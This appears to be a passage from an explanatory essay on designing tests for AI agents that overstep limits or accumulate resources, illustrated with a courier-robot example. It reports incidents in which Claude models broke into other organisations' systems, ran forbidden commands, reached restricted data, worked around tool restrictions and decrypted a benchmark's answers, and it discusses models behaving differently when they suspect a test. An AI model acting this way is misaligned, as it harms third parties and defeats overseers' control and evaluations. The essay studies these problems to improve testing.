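In September 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, assessed four incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. All four happened during cybersecurity exercises with the clearly bounded goal of retrieving one piece of secret information. The models were told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Anthropic found recklessness, which it defines as a willingness to take harmful actions "in the narrow pursuit of a task", but no evidence of goals beyond the assigned task.

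These incidents show that a bounded goal doesn't keep an agent within its limits. They are much weaker evidence about modest goals, which are both bounded and easy to reach. Anthropic later built a simulated version of the most serious incident in which the only solution lay outside the permitted area, as if the courier robot's corridor were always blocked. Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%.

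The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, saw similar behaviour in an exercise where it had deliberately turned on internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs (21%), affecting real people and organisations. With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 11% to 35%.

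The October report, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), is more relevant to ordinary jobs. It describes cases in which Claude ran commands it shouldn't have on outside servers, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, reached restricted data, or got around limits on one of its own tools. Anthropic considers these cases much less severe than the September ones and says they had minimal real-world impact. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic calls most of this behaviour "persistence", where Claude can't complete a task as given and "works around a restriction instead of stopping".

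A Korean summary of the October report, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들* (2026), adds that the cases described in detail arose in tasks such as web searches, scientific analysis and filling in forms. Anthropic runs each evaluation task hundreds or thousands of times, so the cases could be rare, and a list of incidents doesn't show how often they happen. The company thinks it might have avoided some of them by stating more clearly which targets and actions it allowed.

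Overstepping a limit to finish a job is different from accumulating resources. A courier robot that takes another robot's battery because its own has died has overstepped, but it may have no use for a spare. In one of the September incidents, Claude Mythos 5 looked for money to pay for a service in its plan, and when it couldn't find any, it switched to a free service. This is consistent with the argument about instrumental convergence, because it sought a resource for a bounded goal, but it did so only to complete the next step. A test for accumulation should check whether an agent takes more than the next step requires and whether it keeps what it took after the job is done.

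### What can mislead a test

The wording of the instructions can create the behaviour that the test is meant to detect. If the developers tell the courier to deliver the parcel whatever it takes, they have in effect cancelled the 5-point step penalty, and the battery becomes worth fetching whenever there is time. A robot that obeys will then look like one that gathers batteries regardless of its instructions. Milder wording can also matter. In both studies of permissions, the standard prompt allows agents to try other tools after a failure, which could encourage some of the switching that the studies measure.

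A shorter deadline leaves an agent less time for a detour, but it also puts the agent under pressure, which may lead it to cut corners. A tester needs to separate these two effects. *PropensityBench* (2025) increases the pressure in stages, with deadlines from more than six months away to less than an hour and increasingly urgent wording. The courier's developers could state the number of steps neutrally in one version of the test and add urgent language in another. They should also let the robot stop and report a problem without losing more points than it would for an ordinary failure. In one of the September incidents, the model broke into other organisations' systems after trying and failing to abort its task.

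An agent may also suspect that it is in a test. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model recognised BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, and decrypted the test's answers. Suspicion could make the courier leave the batteries alone to look well-behaved, or take them because it thinks no real person would miss them. In Anthropic's simulations, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. The surroundings were indeed simulated, so the result doesn't show what the models would do in a real system.

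Asking the agent what it believes is unreliable. Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, and Anthropic at first accepted this as the explanation for its behaviour. The researchers then restarted the model from points partway through the incident and edited the evidence it saw. When the surroundings looked more real, the model was more likely to mention possible harm, but its actions hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 became much less likely to continue the attack when they added clues that nobody had authorised it. Another model had stopped by itself in the original run but went on attacking in most of the restarted runs. The courier's developers could likewise restart the robot many times at the store-room door, changing only the sign on the door.

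An agent's text answers also may not match what it would do, a problem that affects benchmarks such as InstrumentalEval too. A model that describes emptying a store room may be playing the role the scenario seems to call for, and one that answers that it would take a single battery may act differently when it has the chance. A better test gives the agent working tools and counts the batteries it takes.

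A test can also be so easy that the resource has no value. If the simulated corridor is never blocked, every competent robot will drive past the store room, and the result won't show how the robot would behave in a building where corridors do get blocked. Someone who tested the two Qwen models only with tools that always worked might have approved both for jobs where tools sometimes fail.
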